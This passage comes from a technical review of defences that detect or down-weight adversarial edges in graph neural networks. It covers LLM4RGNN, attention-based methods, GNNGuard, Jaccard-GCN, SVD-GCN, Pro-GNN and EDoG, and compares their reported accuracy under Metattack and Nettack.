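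The model's training labels come partly from simulated attacks and partly from GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attacked TAPE-Arxiv23, a clean citation network of about 46,000 papers, with Metattack, Nettack and a third gradient-based attack. They gave GPT-4 the titles and abstracts of pairs of papers and asked for a short analysis and a relevance score from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant). Some pairs were edges that the attacks had added, and the others were genuine edges, including ones that the attacks had deleted.

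GPT-4 made mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues checked its scores against their record of which edges the attack had added. They kept an added edge only if GPT-4 scored it 1 to 3, and a genuine edge only if GPT-4 scored it 4 to 6. This left 26,518 examples, which cost about $247 to produce. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that a defender can run locally, to imitate GPT-4's analyses and scores.

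The filter removes wrong answers, but it also removes the hardest edges, which are adversarial edges between related papers and genuine citations between papers that look unrelated. So the local model never trains on them. Zhang and colleagues tried giving GPT-4 the correct answer and asking it for a justification, which keeps the hard cases. With 7,500 examples, the resulting model missed 165 adversarial edges on Cora, compared with 114 for the filtered version. They think GPT-4's analyses used the answer, which the local model doesn't have when it judges new edges.

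To clean an attacked graph, the local language model scores every edge and LLM4RGNN deletes those at or below a threshold. Scoring every possible pair with the language model to find missing edges would take far too long, so Zhang and colleagues train a small neural network on its outputs. The network receives a numerical summary of each paper's text and predicts whether two papers should be linked. Each node can gain up to nine new edges, depending on the settings. Adding edges restores some of those the attacker deleted, which a detector like GOOD-AT can't do.

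### What LLM4RGNN found, and what it added

The next table shows results under Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges. The last two columns give the accuracy of a GCN with LLM4RGNN and that of the best competing defence, out of up to four.

| Dataset | Edges before attack | Adversarial edges removed (%) | New edges added | Best other (%) | LLM4RGNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5,429 | 90.3 | 9,878 | 78.70 | 81.41 |
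| Citeseer | 4,225 | 89.1 | 7,215 | 70.00 | 74.12 |
| PubMed | 44,338 | 56.9 | 97,057 | 84.94 | 84.99 |
| OGBN-Arxiv (part) | 33,520 | 96.3 | 52,621 | 58.24 | 69.17 |
| OGBN-Products (part) | 29,676 | 69.5 | 46,827 | 72.21 | 76.57 |

The largest gain was on OGBN-Arxiv, where the undefended GCN fell to 34.0%. The language model had trained on similar papers, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that one tuned to the defender's own field would do even better. The original model also transferred to products sold on Amazon, though it found fewer adversarial edges there.

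In every row, LLM4RGNN added more edges than the graph originally had. The GNN then works on a graph that comes largely from the text, which probably explains the result on PubMed, where more than 40% of the adversarial edges remained but the new edges greatly outnumbered them. On Cora, most of the gain came from deleting edges, which raised the GCN's accuracy from 57.4% to 78.7%. The new edges added another 2.7 points.

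LLM4RGNN also improved accuracy under two other attacks. On Cora, a GCN classified 55.1% of the targeted nodes correctly after Nettack made five changes per target, and LLM4RGNN raised this to 84.1%. The other attack, DICE, wasn't in the training data, but it follows the same pattern as the attacks that were, because it links random nodes of different classes and cuts links within classes. On the complete OGBN-Arxiv network at a 40% budget, LLM4RGNN raised accuracy from 56.8% to 68.4%.

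Zhang and colleagues count the adversarial edges that survive but not the genuine ones that their method deletes, so false removals are again hard to judge. Deletion alone gave 83.8% accuracy on unattacked Cora, only about half a point below the plain GCN. But they searched a lower range of thresholds for one group of experiments, apparently those without an attack, to avoid deleting too many edges. A defender who doesn't know whether the graph was attacked wouldn't know which range to use. In the same comparison, GraphEdit, an earlier method that uses a language model to correct ordinary noise in graphs, reached only 76.4% on unattacked Cora, so a language model's edits can considerably reduce accuracy.

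Running the model is slow but much faster than manual review. It takes about 0.7 seconds per edge. Judging ten million edges one at a time would take roughly 1,900 hours, compared with about 33,000 hours for Tuenti's analysts. Processing many edges in parallel reduced the total to seven hours on the complete OGBN-Arxiv network, which has 1.2 million edges.

### Graphs without informative text

A language model can judge an edge only if the text of its two nodes gives some evidence of whether they belong together. The survey *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (Xue, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as relying on homophily, with the language model estimating whether two nodes belong to the same class and recommending an edge if they do. The survey lists graphs without text as a weakness that future work should address.

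Citation networks suit this approach unusually well. Friends on a social network may share no interests that appear in their profiles, so a language model that compares two accounts for similarity would have little evidence to use. In online transaction networks, the same comparison could mislead the model because fraudsters, as Yang and colleagues note, tend to connect to customers rather than to one another.

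Even where text exists, an attacker may control it. Zhang and colleagues randomly replaced 10% to 40% of the text in Cora and Citeseer, and accuracy changed by less than two points. A fraudster could do much more damage than random replacement by writing a profile that matches those of the intended victims.

### Has the model seen the papers before?

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, warn that tests on Cora, PubMed and OGBN-Products may overstate robustness because these datasets were likely in the language models' training data. If a model that judges edges has also been trained on a paper's reference list, it may simply remember which citations are genuine.

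Ma and colleagues checked for an effect of prior exposure by including TAPE-Arxiv23, a dataset that appeared after many of the models they tested. They combined eight ways of turning text into node features with three types of GNN, and ran six attacks on edges and three on text. The models with language-model features were more robust than one with simple word-based features, and the gains were not systematically linked to prior exposure.

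This is reassuring about features but is weaker evidence about edge judgements. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on TAPE-Arxiv23 and tested it on older datasets, so the model may have remembered some citations. A stricter test would use papers published after the language model's training ended. TAPE-Arxiv23 no longer meets that condition for recent models because it dates from 2023.

Better features alone don't remove the need to find adversarial edges. When Zhang and colleagues tested six GNNs with language-model features against a 20% Metattack, accuracy still fell by 23.1% on average, compared with 35.5% for a plain GCN. Ma and colleagues therefore also use the language models' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each node's text, to clean the attacked graph before training. They report large gains in robustness, and in some cases better accuracy than on the clean graph.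 But an attack they designed to change edges and text together did more damage than changing either alone. This is a particular concern for defences that use the text to judge the edges, because the attacker can change the text too.

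## Do attention weights reveal adversarial edges?

The trained detectors described so far need examples of adversarial edges, and the language model needs text. A graph attention network (GAT) needs neither, and it assigns every edge a weight called an attention coefficient. If training on node labels alone gave adversarial edges low coefficients, a defender could sort the edges by coefficient and inspect those with the lowest.

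### What node labels teach a GAT

Training on node labels does provide some signal about edges. If each neighbour's message is a single number $m_j$, the output at node $i$ is $z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} m_j$, and the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial e_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,(m_j - z_i)$$

Raising a neighbour's raw score $e_{ij}$ therefore moves the output towards that neighbour's message. In the nine-neighbour example, all coefficients start at 1/9 and the output is -0.11, so the derivative of the output with respect to $e_{ij}$ is +0.12 for a genuine neighbour and -0.10 for an adversarial one. If the paper is in the training set, training raises the scores of genuine neighbours and lowers those of adversarial ones.

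GAT learns its attention weights from a loss that covers only labelled nodes, often about 10% of the graph. It scores all edges with the same small network, so what it learns at one node helps elsewhere only if the features there are similar. The training signal also fades once the model fits a node's label, which it may do from the node's own features, such as the words of a paper in a citation graph, without correcting its attention. In an evasion attack, the adversarial edges are added after training, so the model cannot have learned from them.

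The results are mixed. GAT did no better than GCN in the Metattack tests on Cora described earlier. Zhang and Zitnik found the same for Nettack on Cora, where GAT classified 24.5% of the targeted nodes correctly and GCN 25.0%. On Citeseer, GAT did better, with 26.5% against 17.5%. The most direct evidence on detection comes from Tang and colleagues, whose attention model gave adversarial edges slightly higher raw scores than genuine ones when trained without simulated edge labels.

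### Why a low coefficient is a poor detection score

Even if a GAT does give more weight to genuine neighbours, its coefficients are hard to compare across the graph because they sum to 1 at each node. If we leave aside the node's own message, a node's only neighbour gets a coefficient of 1, the highest possible, whatever its raw score and even if the edge is adversarial. The average coefficient is 0.5 at a node with two neighbours and 0.01 at a node with a hundred.

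Suppose a paper has one genuine and one adversarial neighbour, and the model gives the genuine one four times as much weight, so the adversarial edge has a coefficient of 0.2. At another paper with a hundred neighbours, a genuine edge with twice the average weight has a coefficient of only 0.02. A defender who deletes edges with low coefficients would delete this genuine edge first, although the model gave it extra weight and gave the adversarial edge less.

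*Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much attention coefficients vary on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv. The standard deviation could exceed half the mean. On the first three networks, the spread for edges within a class was similar to that of $1/|N(i)|$, the coefficient each neighbour would get if all were weighted equally. Much of the variation therefore reflects how many neighbours a node has. This can hide attacks such as GraD, which tends to link nodes with few neighbours, where coefficients are high.

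Each edge has two attention coefficients, one at each end. An edge between a hub and a paper with no other neighbours has a coefficient near 0 at the hub and 1 at the paper. The larger one matters more for security, because the paper is the node whose prediction the edge can change.

Multiplying each coefficient by the node's number of neighbours makes the average score 1 at every node. But a lone neighbour still always scores exactly 1, and an attacker can make adversarial edges look more normal by adding more of them. If a model gives adversarial neighbours half the weight of genuine ones, each adversarial edge in the nine-neighbour example has a corrected score of 0.69. If the attacker adds twenty edges instead of five, that score rises to 0.86.

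An experimenter who knows which edges are adversarial can avoid the problem by comparing edges only within a node. The nine-neighbour example has 20 pairs of one genuine and one adversarial edge. The experimenter can measure the share of pairs in which the adversarial edge has the lower coefficient, which would be 50% on average if the coefficients were random. This measure does not cover nodes whose neighbours are all adversarial, because they have no such pairs.

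### When can attention separate the edges?

Fountoulakis and colleagues study this question on random graphs from the contextual stochastic block model, which has two classes of roughly equal size. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are not. Both they and *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) analyse the version with one feature per node, in which node $i$'s feature $x_i$ is $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on its class, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The ratio $\kappa = \mu/\sigma$ measures how clearly the features show the class.

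The attention mechanism has to tell same-class edges from cross-class ones. A suitable raw score is

$$e_{ij} = c\,\big(|x_i + x_j| - |x_i - x_j|\big), \qquad c > 0$$

which is $2c$ if both features are +1 or both are -1, and $-2c$ if one is +1 and the other -1. Fountoulakis and colleagues obtain this score from a two-layer network.

The original GAT computes attention scores with only one layer, so it can't give high scores to same-class pairs and low scores to cross-class pairs. It applies an increasing function to a linear function $f$ of the two nodes' features. If the features are $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, $f(+1,+1) + f(-1,-1)$ equals $f(+1,-1) + f(-1,+1)$, so $f$ can't be high for both same-class pairs and low for both cross-class ones. If a neighbour that looks like class one gets extra weight at class-one nodes, it therefore also gets extra weight at class-two nodes.

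When $\mu$ is much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$ in a graph of $n$ nodes, the two-layer network very probably separates all same-class edges from all cross-class edges. Same-class neighbours then share the attention weight almost equally, and cross-class neighbours get almost none. But the graph is unnecessary in this regime, because a linear classifier that uses only the features also classifies every node correctly. For a graph the size of Cora, the linear classifier can do this once $\kappa$ reaches about 4.

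In the hard regime, where $\kappa$ is smaller, some cross-class edges look like same-class ones. Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that the best classifier of edges, given both nodes' features, misses at least a share $2(1-\Phi(\kappa))^2$ of the cross-class edges, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\kappa = 1$ this is 5%, but the bound is loose. If $p = q$, the best rule flags an edge when the two features have opposite signs, and its error rates follow directly:

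| $\kappa$ | Nodes misclassified from features alone (%) | Cross-class edges missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 43 |
| 1 | 16 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The same rule wrongly flags same-class edges at the rate in the last column. At $\kappa = 2$, features alone classify nearly 98% of nodes correctly. Yet if 1% of edges were adversarial edges between classes, and all genuine edges stayed within a class, only 18% of the flagged edges would be adversarial. Real graphs also contain genuine edges between classes, which this rule would flag too.

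Fountoulakis and colleagues study the original GAT in the hard regime, where $\kappa$ stays bounded as the graph grows. They show that at almost every node, at least 90% of the neighbours from each class get a coefficient within a constant factor of $1/|N(i)|$. That constant factor can still matter a great deal, although they describe the coefficients as uniform. In the nine-neighbour example, the model is right whenever a genuine neighbour has more than 1.25 times the weight of an adversarial one.

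Even a mechanism that is told which edges cross classes misclassifies some nodes if the features are noisy enough, because the messages from genuine neighbours are noisy too. Compared with plain averaging, this information reduces the distance between class means below which errors are unavoidable by a factor of about $(p+q)/|p-q|$, which is five when $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$.

Attention can protect predictions without identifying the adversarial edges. The two-layer attention mechanism can match the best linear classifier on the features, however misleading the graph is, by giving most of the weight to a node's own message. High accuracy under attack is therefore not evidence that a model's attention weights reveal the adversarial edges.

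These results show what attention could do with suitable parameters, but not whether training finds them. Fountoulakis and colleagues set the parameters by formula in their experiments, and on real graphs they artificially moved the class means apart. Their main theorems also assume that nodes have on the order of $\log^2 n$ neighbours or more. For Cora, $\log^2 n$ is about 62, while the average node has four neighbours. Fountoulakis and colleagues expect similar results for sparser graphs but do not prove them.

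The model also assumes that attackers choose pairs at random, which they don't. Metattack mostly links nodes with very dissimilar features, so its edges should be easier to separate than the table suggests. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can instead link nodes with similar features. At $\kappa = 2$, in a two-class graph the size of Cora, about 30 of the roughly 1,350 nodes in the other class have features that look like the target's class. An edge to one of these nodes does little harm in the first layer, where the node passes on only its own feature. But with a second layer, the node also passes on messages from its neighbours, most of which look like the other class.

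### Giving less weight to uncertain nodes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, propose a different source for the weights. Their model, RGCN, represents each node as a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance instead of a single vector. They expect abnormal edges, such as those between communities, to show up as higher variance. In Jin and colleagues' notation, with $\sigma_i$ now standing for node $i$'s variance, the attention score is

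$$\alpha_i = \exp(-\gamma\,\sigma_i)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma = 1$, a node with a variance of 0.1 gets a score of 0.90 and a node with a variance of 2 gets 0.14. The score belongs to the node and applies to its messages to all neighbours, so RGCN can't single out one bad edge of an otherwise normal node.

RGCN gives less weight to messages from nodes with high variance, which is a problem when an attacker links a paper directly to ordinary papers on another topic. The target gains many unrelated neighbours, while each of them gains only one, so the target probably has the highest variance. RGCN then reduces the weight of the messages the target sends, but the misleading messages it receives keep most of their weight.

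Zhang and Zitnik's tests fit this explanation. Nettack changed either the target node's own edges (direct) or those of five of its neighbours (influence). The table gives percent accuracy on the target nodes for Nettack and on the test set for Metattack with a 20% budget. The last column shows results for a GCN with GNNGuard.

| Attack | Dataset | GCN | RGCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | Cora | 25.0 | 21.5 | 70.5 |
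| | Citeseer | 17.5 | 23.0 | 72.0 |
| | OGBN-Arxiv | 23.5 | 24.5 | 42.5 |
| Nettack, influence | Cora | 41.0 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| | Citeseer | 43.5 | 57.5 | 74.5 |
| | OGBN-Arxiv | 54.5 | 62.0 | 72.5 |
| Metattack | Cora | 57.8 | 57.1 | 71.4 |
| | Citeseer | 60.1 | 58.3 | 68.1 |
| | OGBN-Arxiv | 41.0 | 43.6 | 44.4 |

RGCN barely helped against direct attacks but raised accuracy by 7.5 to 19.5 points against influence attacks, where the misleading information has to pass through the attacked neighbours. Zhang and Zitnik suggest that RGCN's Gaussian layers can't absorb the effect when all the adversarial edges are close to one target.

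Jin and colleagues found that, against Metattack on Cora, RGCN was 6.5 points more accurate than GCN at a 10% budget, 1.1 points more accurate at 20% and slightly less accurate at 25%. They also report that attacked nodes have higher variances than normal ones. This supports using variance to find affected nodes, but a node's variance doesn't show which of its edges are adversarial.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, apply the uncertainty of both endpoints to each edge. Their method, UAG, uses two measures of uncertainty. For model uncertainty, it runs a GCN many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions for a node vary. For data uncertainty, a second GCN predicts how many different labels occur within two links of the node. If $U_u$ is the uncertainty of node $u$, the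 weights are

$$a_u = \exp(-\zeta\, U_u), \qquad a_{uv} = \min(a_u, a_v)$$

where $\zeta$ depends on how widely the uncertainties are spread across the graph. The full method computes a node's weight from each measure and uses the smaller one.

Like Íntegro, UAG reduces the weight of all of a suspected victim's edges, including the genuine ones. If the paper in the nine-neighbour example is the most uncertain node in its neighbourhood, all nine neighbours' messages get the same weight, so the five still outweigh the four. However, the weighting can prevent the paper from causing errors at other nodes.

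In Feng and colleagues' tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, UAG was more accurate than GCN, GAT and RGCN under random additions, Metattack and DICE. They don't report how many adversarial edges received low weights. Their plot of edge weights under random attacks shows more weights close to zero as the attack grows, but it doesn't separate adversarial edges from genuine ones, so the genuine edges of uncertain nodes could account for part of the change.

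UAG also needs the clean graph, which a defender against poisoning doesn't have. Feng and colleagues train the data-uncertainty model using the number of different labels around each node in that graph. On a poisoned graph, adversarial edges would increase some of those counts, and the model would learn from the inflated numbers.

### GNNGuard

GNNGuard replaces GAT's learned scoring function with a fixed rule: similar nodes get more weight. In each layer, it computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of the two nodes' current representations and divides it by the total for the neighbourhood:

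$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{d_u}{d_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{d_u + 1}$$

The sum runs over $u$'s neighbours, and $d_u$ counts the neighbours with nonzero similarity to $u$. The weight $\alpha_{uu}$ applies to the node's own message.

Suppose the four genuine neighbours in the nine-neighbour example have a similarity of 0.4 to the paper and the five adversarial ones 0.1. The genuine neighbours then get weights of 0.17 and the adversarial ones 0.04. With the paper's own weight of 0.1, the output is

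$$0.1 + 4 \times 0.171 - 5 \times 0.043 \approx +0.57$$

and the model is right without deleting anything. But the rule has the same normalisation problem as GAT. If a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour gets a weight of 0.5 whether its similarity is 0.9 or 0.01.

To prune edges, GNNGuard then puts each edge's two weights into a vector $c_{uv} = [\alpha_{uv}, \alpha_{vu}]$, computes $\sigma(c_{uv}W)$ with learned parameters $W$, and sets the weight to zero if the result is below 0.5. If $\sigma$ is the usual sigmoid function, the formula needs a constant term that Zhang and Zitnik do not show. Without one, the result is below 0.5 exactly when $c_{uv}W$ is negative. Both weights contain the similarity $s_{uv}$ as a factor, and a positive factor does not change the sign of $c_{uv}W$. As long as the similarity is positive, pruning would therefore not depend on how similar the two nodes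 are.

Even with a constant term, normalising the weights makes pruning depend on the number of neighbours. If all neighbours are equally similar, each gets a weight of 0.33 at a node with two neighbours and 0.01 at a node with a hundred. A cut-off that removes weak edges at the first node could remove most of the edges at the second.

The last step carries part of the previous layer's weights into the next:

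$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$ is the weight after pruning in layer $k$, and $\beta$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Abrupt changes to the graph between layers could make training unstable, and this memory prevents them. An edge that survived the first layer can therefore keep some weight after the second layer prunes it.

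Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard's pruning and memory separately under direct Nettack attacks on OGBN-Arxiv. With a GCN, accuracy on the targeted nodes was 23.5% undefended, 35.0% with GNNGuard but no pruning, 40.5% with GNNGuard but no memory, and 42.5% with both. With a GAT, removing pruning reduced accuracy from 52.0% to 31.5%, so pruning edges can matter more than weighting them.

"GNNGuard: Defending Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks" reports that GNNGuard restores accuracy to a level comparable to no attack, but for targeted attacks this comparison is too favourable to the defence. The accuracy without an attack, 82.6% for a GCN on Cora, covers the whole test set. The model had classified all 40 targets correctly before the attack, so its accuracy on them was effectively 100%. With GNNGuard, accuracy on the attacked targets was 70.5%, so the model still misclassified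 nearly three in ten.

Under Metattack, GNNGuard was the best defence in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset in the full results, although Zhang and Zitnik claim 19 in their text. The gain on Cora depended on the attack budget. At 25%, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9%, but at 5% it raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6%. On a platform where far fewer than 5% of edges are adversarial, overall accuracy might barely show whether the defence works.

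All of these figures measure final accuracy, and Zhang and Zitnik do not report how many adversarial edges GNNGuard pruned or how many genuine edges it removed by mistake. In their case study, Nettack added four citations of artificial intelligence papers to a paper on internet technology that had four genuine neighbours. Without the defence, a GNN predicted artificial intelligence, but with GNNGuard it predicted the correct topic with a confidence of 0.489, close to the 0.536 before the attack. They do not report the weights of the four false citations.

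GNNGuard can also compare nodes by the patterns of edges around them when linked nodes don't have similar features. Zhang and Zitnik tested this on a graph of 1,000 nodes without features, in which a node's class was its structural role. They measured similarity by counting small connection patterns near each node. Direct Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy to 38.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%. But every edge the attacker adds changes those counts, so the attacker can influence the evidence GNNGuard uses to judge that edge.

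## Can features, link prediction or the graph's spectrum reveal adversarial edges?

GNNGuard weights an edge by the similarity of its two nodes, without needing edge labels or a clean graph. Other defences score edges by shared features, by the spectrum of the adjacency matrix or by how well a model can predict them. All of these methods rely on an assumption about what genuine edges look like, rather than on a known set of perturbed edges, and they penalise genuine edges that don't fit. Researchers rarely count these false removals, so a loss of accuracy on an unattacked graph is often the only sign of them.

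### Shared features

Jaccard-GCN, which dates from 2019, deletes edges between nodes with few features in common and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. As Jin and colleagues explain, it relies on attackers' tendency to add edges between dissimilar nodes. For two papers $u$ and $v$, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be 1 if the paper contains word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity, as Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024) write it in *Perseus*, is

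$$J_{uv} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sum_i (u_i + v_i - u_i v_i)}$$

which is the number of words in both papers divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose every paper in the nine-neighbour example has 20 words. A genuine neighbour that shares five words with the target has a similarity of 5/35, or 0.14. An adversarial neighbour that shares one word has a similarity of 1/39, or 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 would delete the five adversarial edges and keep the four genuine ones. It would also delete a genuine citation to a paper from another field that shares only one word with the target.

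Zero is a natural threshold for a defender without edge labels, because it deletes only edges between papers that share no words. If each paper contained 20 of Cora's 1,433 words at random, two papers would share no words about 75% of the time, so this rule would catch about 75% of randomly added edges. The defender can also count how many edges a threshold would delete. If it would delete 5% of all edges, and the defender thinks that at most 1% are adversarial, at least four in five of the deleted edges would be genuine.

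The rule fails on graphs where linked nodes differ. In an online market, edges join buyers to sellers, who may have almost no features in common, so Jaccard-GCN would delete most genuine sales and keep a fake edge between two sellers. Polblogs, a network of political blogs, has no node features, so some researchers give each blog one feature that no other blog has. Every pair of blogs then has a similarity of zero, and a rule that deletes edges with zero similarity deletes every edge.

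Perseus, a method by Xia and colleagues, trains a GNN on the most trustworthy edges first and adds the others in stages until the whole graph is restored. It ranks edges by their entries in the matrix $MJM$, where $J$ holds the Jaccard similarities between all pairs of nodes and $M = (I - \alpha A)^{-1}$ accounts for more distant nodes, giving less weight to longer paths. An edge can therefore rank highly if the neighbourhoods at its two ends are similar, even when the two papers share few words. On Cora under a 20% Metattack, this ranking separated adversarial from genuine edges better than plain Jaccard similarity did. Perseus keeps every genuine edge, but it also restores the adversarial ones, so the model must by then have learned enough from the other edges to resist them.

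### The spectrum of the adjacency matrix

SVD-GCN (2020) assumes that genuine edges form broad patterns, such as groups of papers that cite one another, and that adversarial edges do not. A singular value decomposition splits the attacked adjacency matrix $\tilde{A}$ into simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. SVD-GCN keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$\tilde{A} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

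The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$. According to Jin and colleagues, the method came from the observation that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values, which this approximation discards.

Suppose a graph has two groups of 50 nodes, and each node is linked only to itself and every other node in its group. The matrix has two patterns, each with a singular value of 50. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups and the defender keeps only the two strongest patterns, that edge's weight falls from 1 to about 0.04, while the genuine edges keep almost all of their weight.

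If the graph also contains two genuine nodes linked only to each other and themselves, their pattern has a singular value of 2, so the approximation drops it and their edge disappears. Cora has many sparsely connected papers, and their genuine edges are at risk in the same way. An attacker can also create a broad pattern by linking one node to all 50 members of the other group, and those edges keep nearly all of their weight.

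SVD-GCN gives every pair of nodes a weight, including pairs with no edge, instead of listing suspect edges, so counting false removals would require a cut-off on these weights. The defender has to choose a rank $r$ instead of a similarity threshold, and without edge labels can only do so by comparing accuracy on validation nodes at several ranks.

### Learning the graph and the model together

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN change the graph before training. Pro-GNN, also from 2020, learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ at the same time as the GNN's parameters $\theta$:

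$$\min_{S,\,\theta}\; \|\tilde{A} - S\|_F^2 + \alpha \|S\|_1 + \beta \|S\|_* + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \gamma\, \ell_{\text{train}}(\theta; S)$$

$S$ must be symmetric, with entries between 0 and 1. The five terms have different purposes:

- $\|\tilde{A} - S\|_F^2$ adds up the squared changes to the attacked graph, so $S$ stays close to it.
- $\|S\|_1$ adds up all the weights, which favours a graph with few edges.
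- $\|S\|_*$ adds up the singular values, which favours broad patterns, as in SVD-GCN.
- $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X)$, in which $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian matrix of $S$, penalises weight between nodes with different features, as in Jaccard-GCN.
- $\ell_{\text{train}}$ is the usual classification loss on the training labels.

The feature term equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{ij} S_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the two nodes' features after dividing each by the square root of the node's number of neighbours. If we set aside the third and fifth terms and treat $\delta_{ij}$ as fixed, the best weight for an existing edge is

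$$S_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2} - \frac{\lambda\,\delta_{ij}}{4}$$

or zero if this is negative. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, an edge with $\delta = 0.2$ gets a weight of 0.85 and one with $\delta = 1.6$ gets 0.15. Pro-GNN therefore has no explicit threshold, but the coefficients do the same job, and the defender still has to choose them.

The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the three methods under two attacks. The Nettack figures come from He and colleagues, who attacked test nodes with more than ten neighbours and made at most five changes per node. The Metattack figures are for a 20% budget and come from *Grimm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

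| Method | Cora, no attack | Cora, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, no attack | Citeseer, Nettack | Citeseer, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 43.3 | 62.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 78.9 | 63.2 | 73.2 | 82.7 | 52.5 | 66.9 |
| SVD-GCN | 77.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.3 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 83.2 | 47.5 | 55.5 |

SVD-GCN was the best of the three against Nettack, the attack that inspired it, but under Metattack it did worse than no defence. It also lost four to five points of accuracy on the unattacked graphs. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN have such losses because they delete clean edges, according to He and colleagues. Pro-GNN lost no accuracy on the unattacked graphs but gave little protection when Nettack made five changes. Its results depend heavily on the graph. On Pubmed, Liu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under Metattack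 from 70.0% to 82.6%.

### EDoG: testing edge detection directly

*EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) measures how well a defence detects adversarial edges, as well as its accuracy after an attack. Its detector is given only the attacked graph and combines a link predictor, a graph generator and an outlier test.

The link predictor learns to distinguish linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. It uses five measures, including the number of common neighbours and the similarity of features, together with a score from a GCN. All existing edges, including adversarial ones, serve as positive examples, but Xu and colleagues expect the adversarial edges to be too few to change what the model learns. An edge is suspicious if the trained model gives it a low probability.

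The graph generator trains on small samples of the graph, each containing the nodes within two links of one node. It rebuilds a sample by adding its edges one at a time in random order, predicting at each step which pair of nodes should be linked next. Edges are suspicious if the generator assigns them a low average probability.

Small samples should keep adversarial edges out of most of the training data. Xu and colleagues report that more than 99% of samples contained no adversarial edges when the attacker added a single edge, and more than 90% contained none under larger attacks. The second figure is surprisingly high for Metattack with a 5% budget. If the added edges were spread evenly, only about 38% of 20-edge samples would contain none, so the added edges must have been concentrated in relatively few neighbourhoods.

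As a precaution, EDoG also trains a second version of the generator without the half of all edges that the link predictor rates as most suspicious. Nearly all of these edges are genuine, but EDoG removes them only for training, and the generator scores them afterward.

Both approaches struggle when an attacker adds many edges to one node, because the new neighbours make one another look normal. In the nine-neighbour example, five neighbours on the same wrong topic are no longer unusual. The outlier test therefore looks at the classes around each end of an edge, using a GNN's predictions where labels are missing. It counts the different classes and how often the two most common ones occur. Most papers have neighbours from one class, while the victim's are split between two. A one-class support vector machine, a standard outlier detector, then gives every edge an outlier score.

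This test has the same weakness as Íntegro's edge weights. The victim's genuine edges share its mixed neighbourhood, so they look unusual too.

For each edge, EDoG averages the two generator scores, and includes the outlier score in the average if the two nodes have more than six neighbours in total. The next table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random adversarial edge gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Rule" is a private graph of 719 transaction rules at a large company, with edges between rules that often trigger together. In the direct attacks, every added edge touches the target, and in the indirect attacks, none does.

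| Attack | Target's neighbours | Cora | Citeseer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1–5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| One edge | over 5 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Several, direct | 1–5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Several, direct | 5–10 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Several, direct | 10–15 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Several, direct | over 15 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Several, indirect | 1–10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
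| Several, indirect | over 10 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Metattack, 5% | – | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

According to the paper's abstract, EDoG achieves an AUC above 0.8 against all four kinds of attack without knowledge of the attack type. The paper's own averages over the three datasets exceed 0.8 for single edges (0.86) and indirect attacks (0.83), but not for direct attacks (0.76) or Metattack (0.73). EDoG's design also contributes little to the near-perfect results on Rule. The Katz index, a much older measure that counts the paths between two nodes and gives less weight to longer ones, scored between 0.91 and 0.98 there.

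Even a high AUC can leave a reviewer with many genuine edges to check before finding the adversarial one. The best AUC on Cora, 0.95, means that about 5% of the genuine edges, or roughly 280, look more suspicious than the adversarial edge. At 12 seconds each, checking them would take almost an hour.

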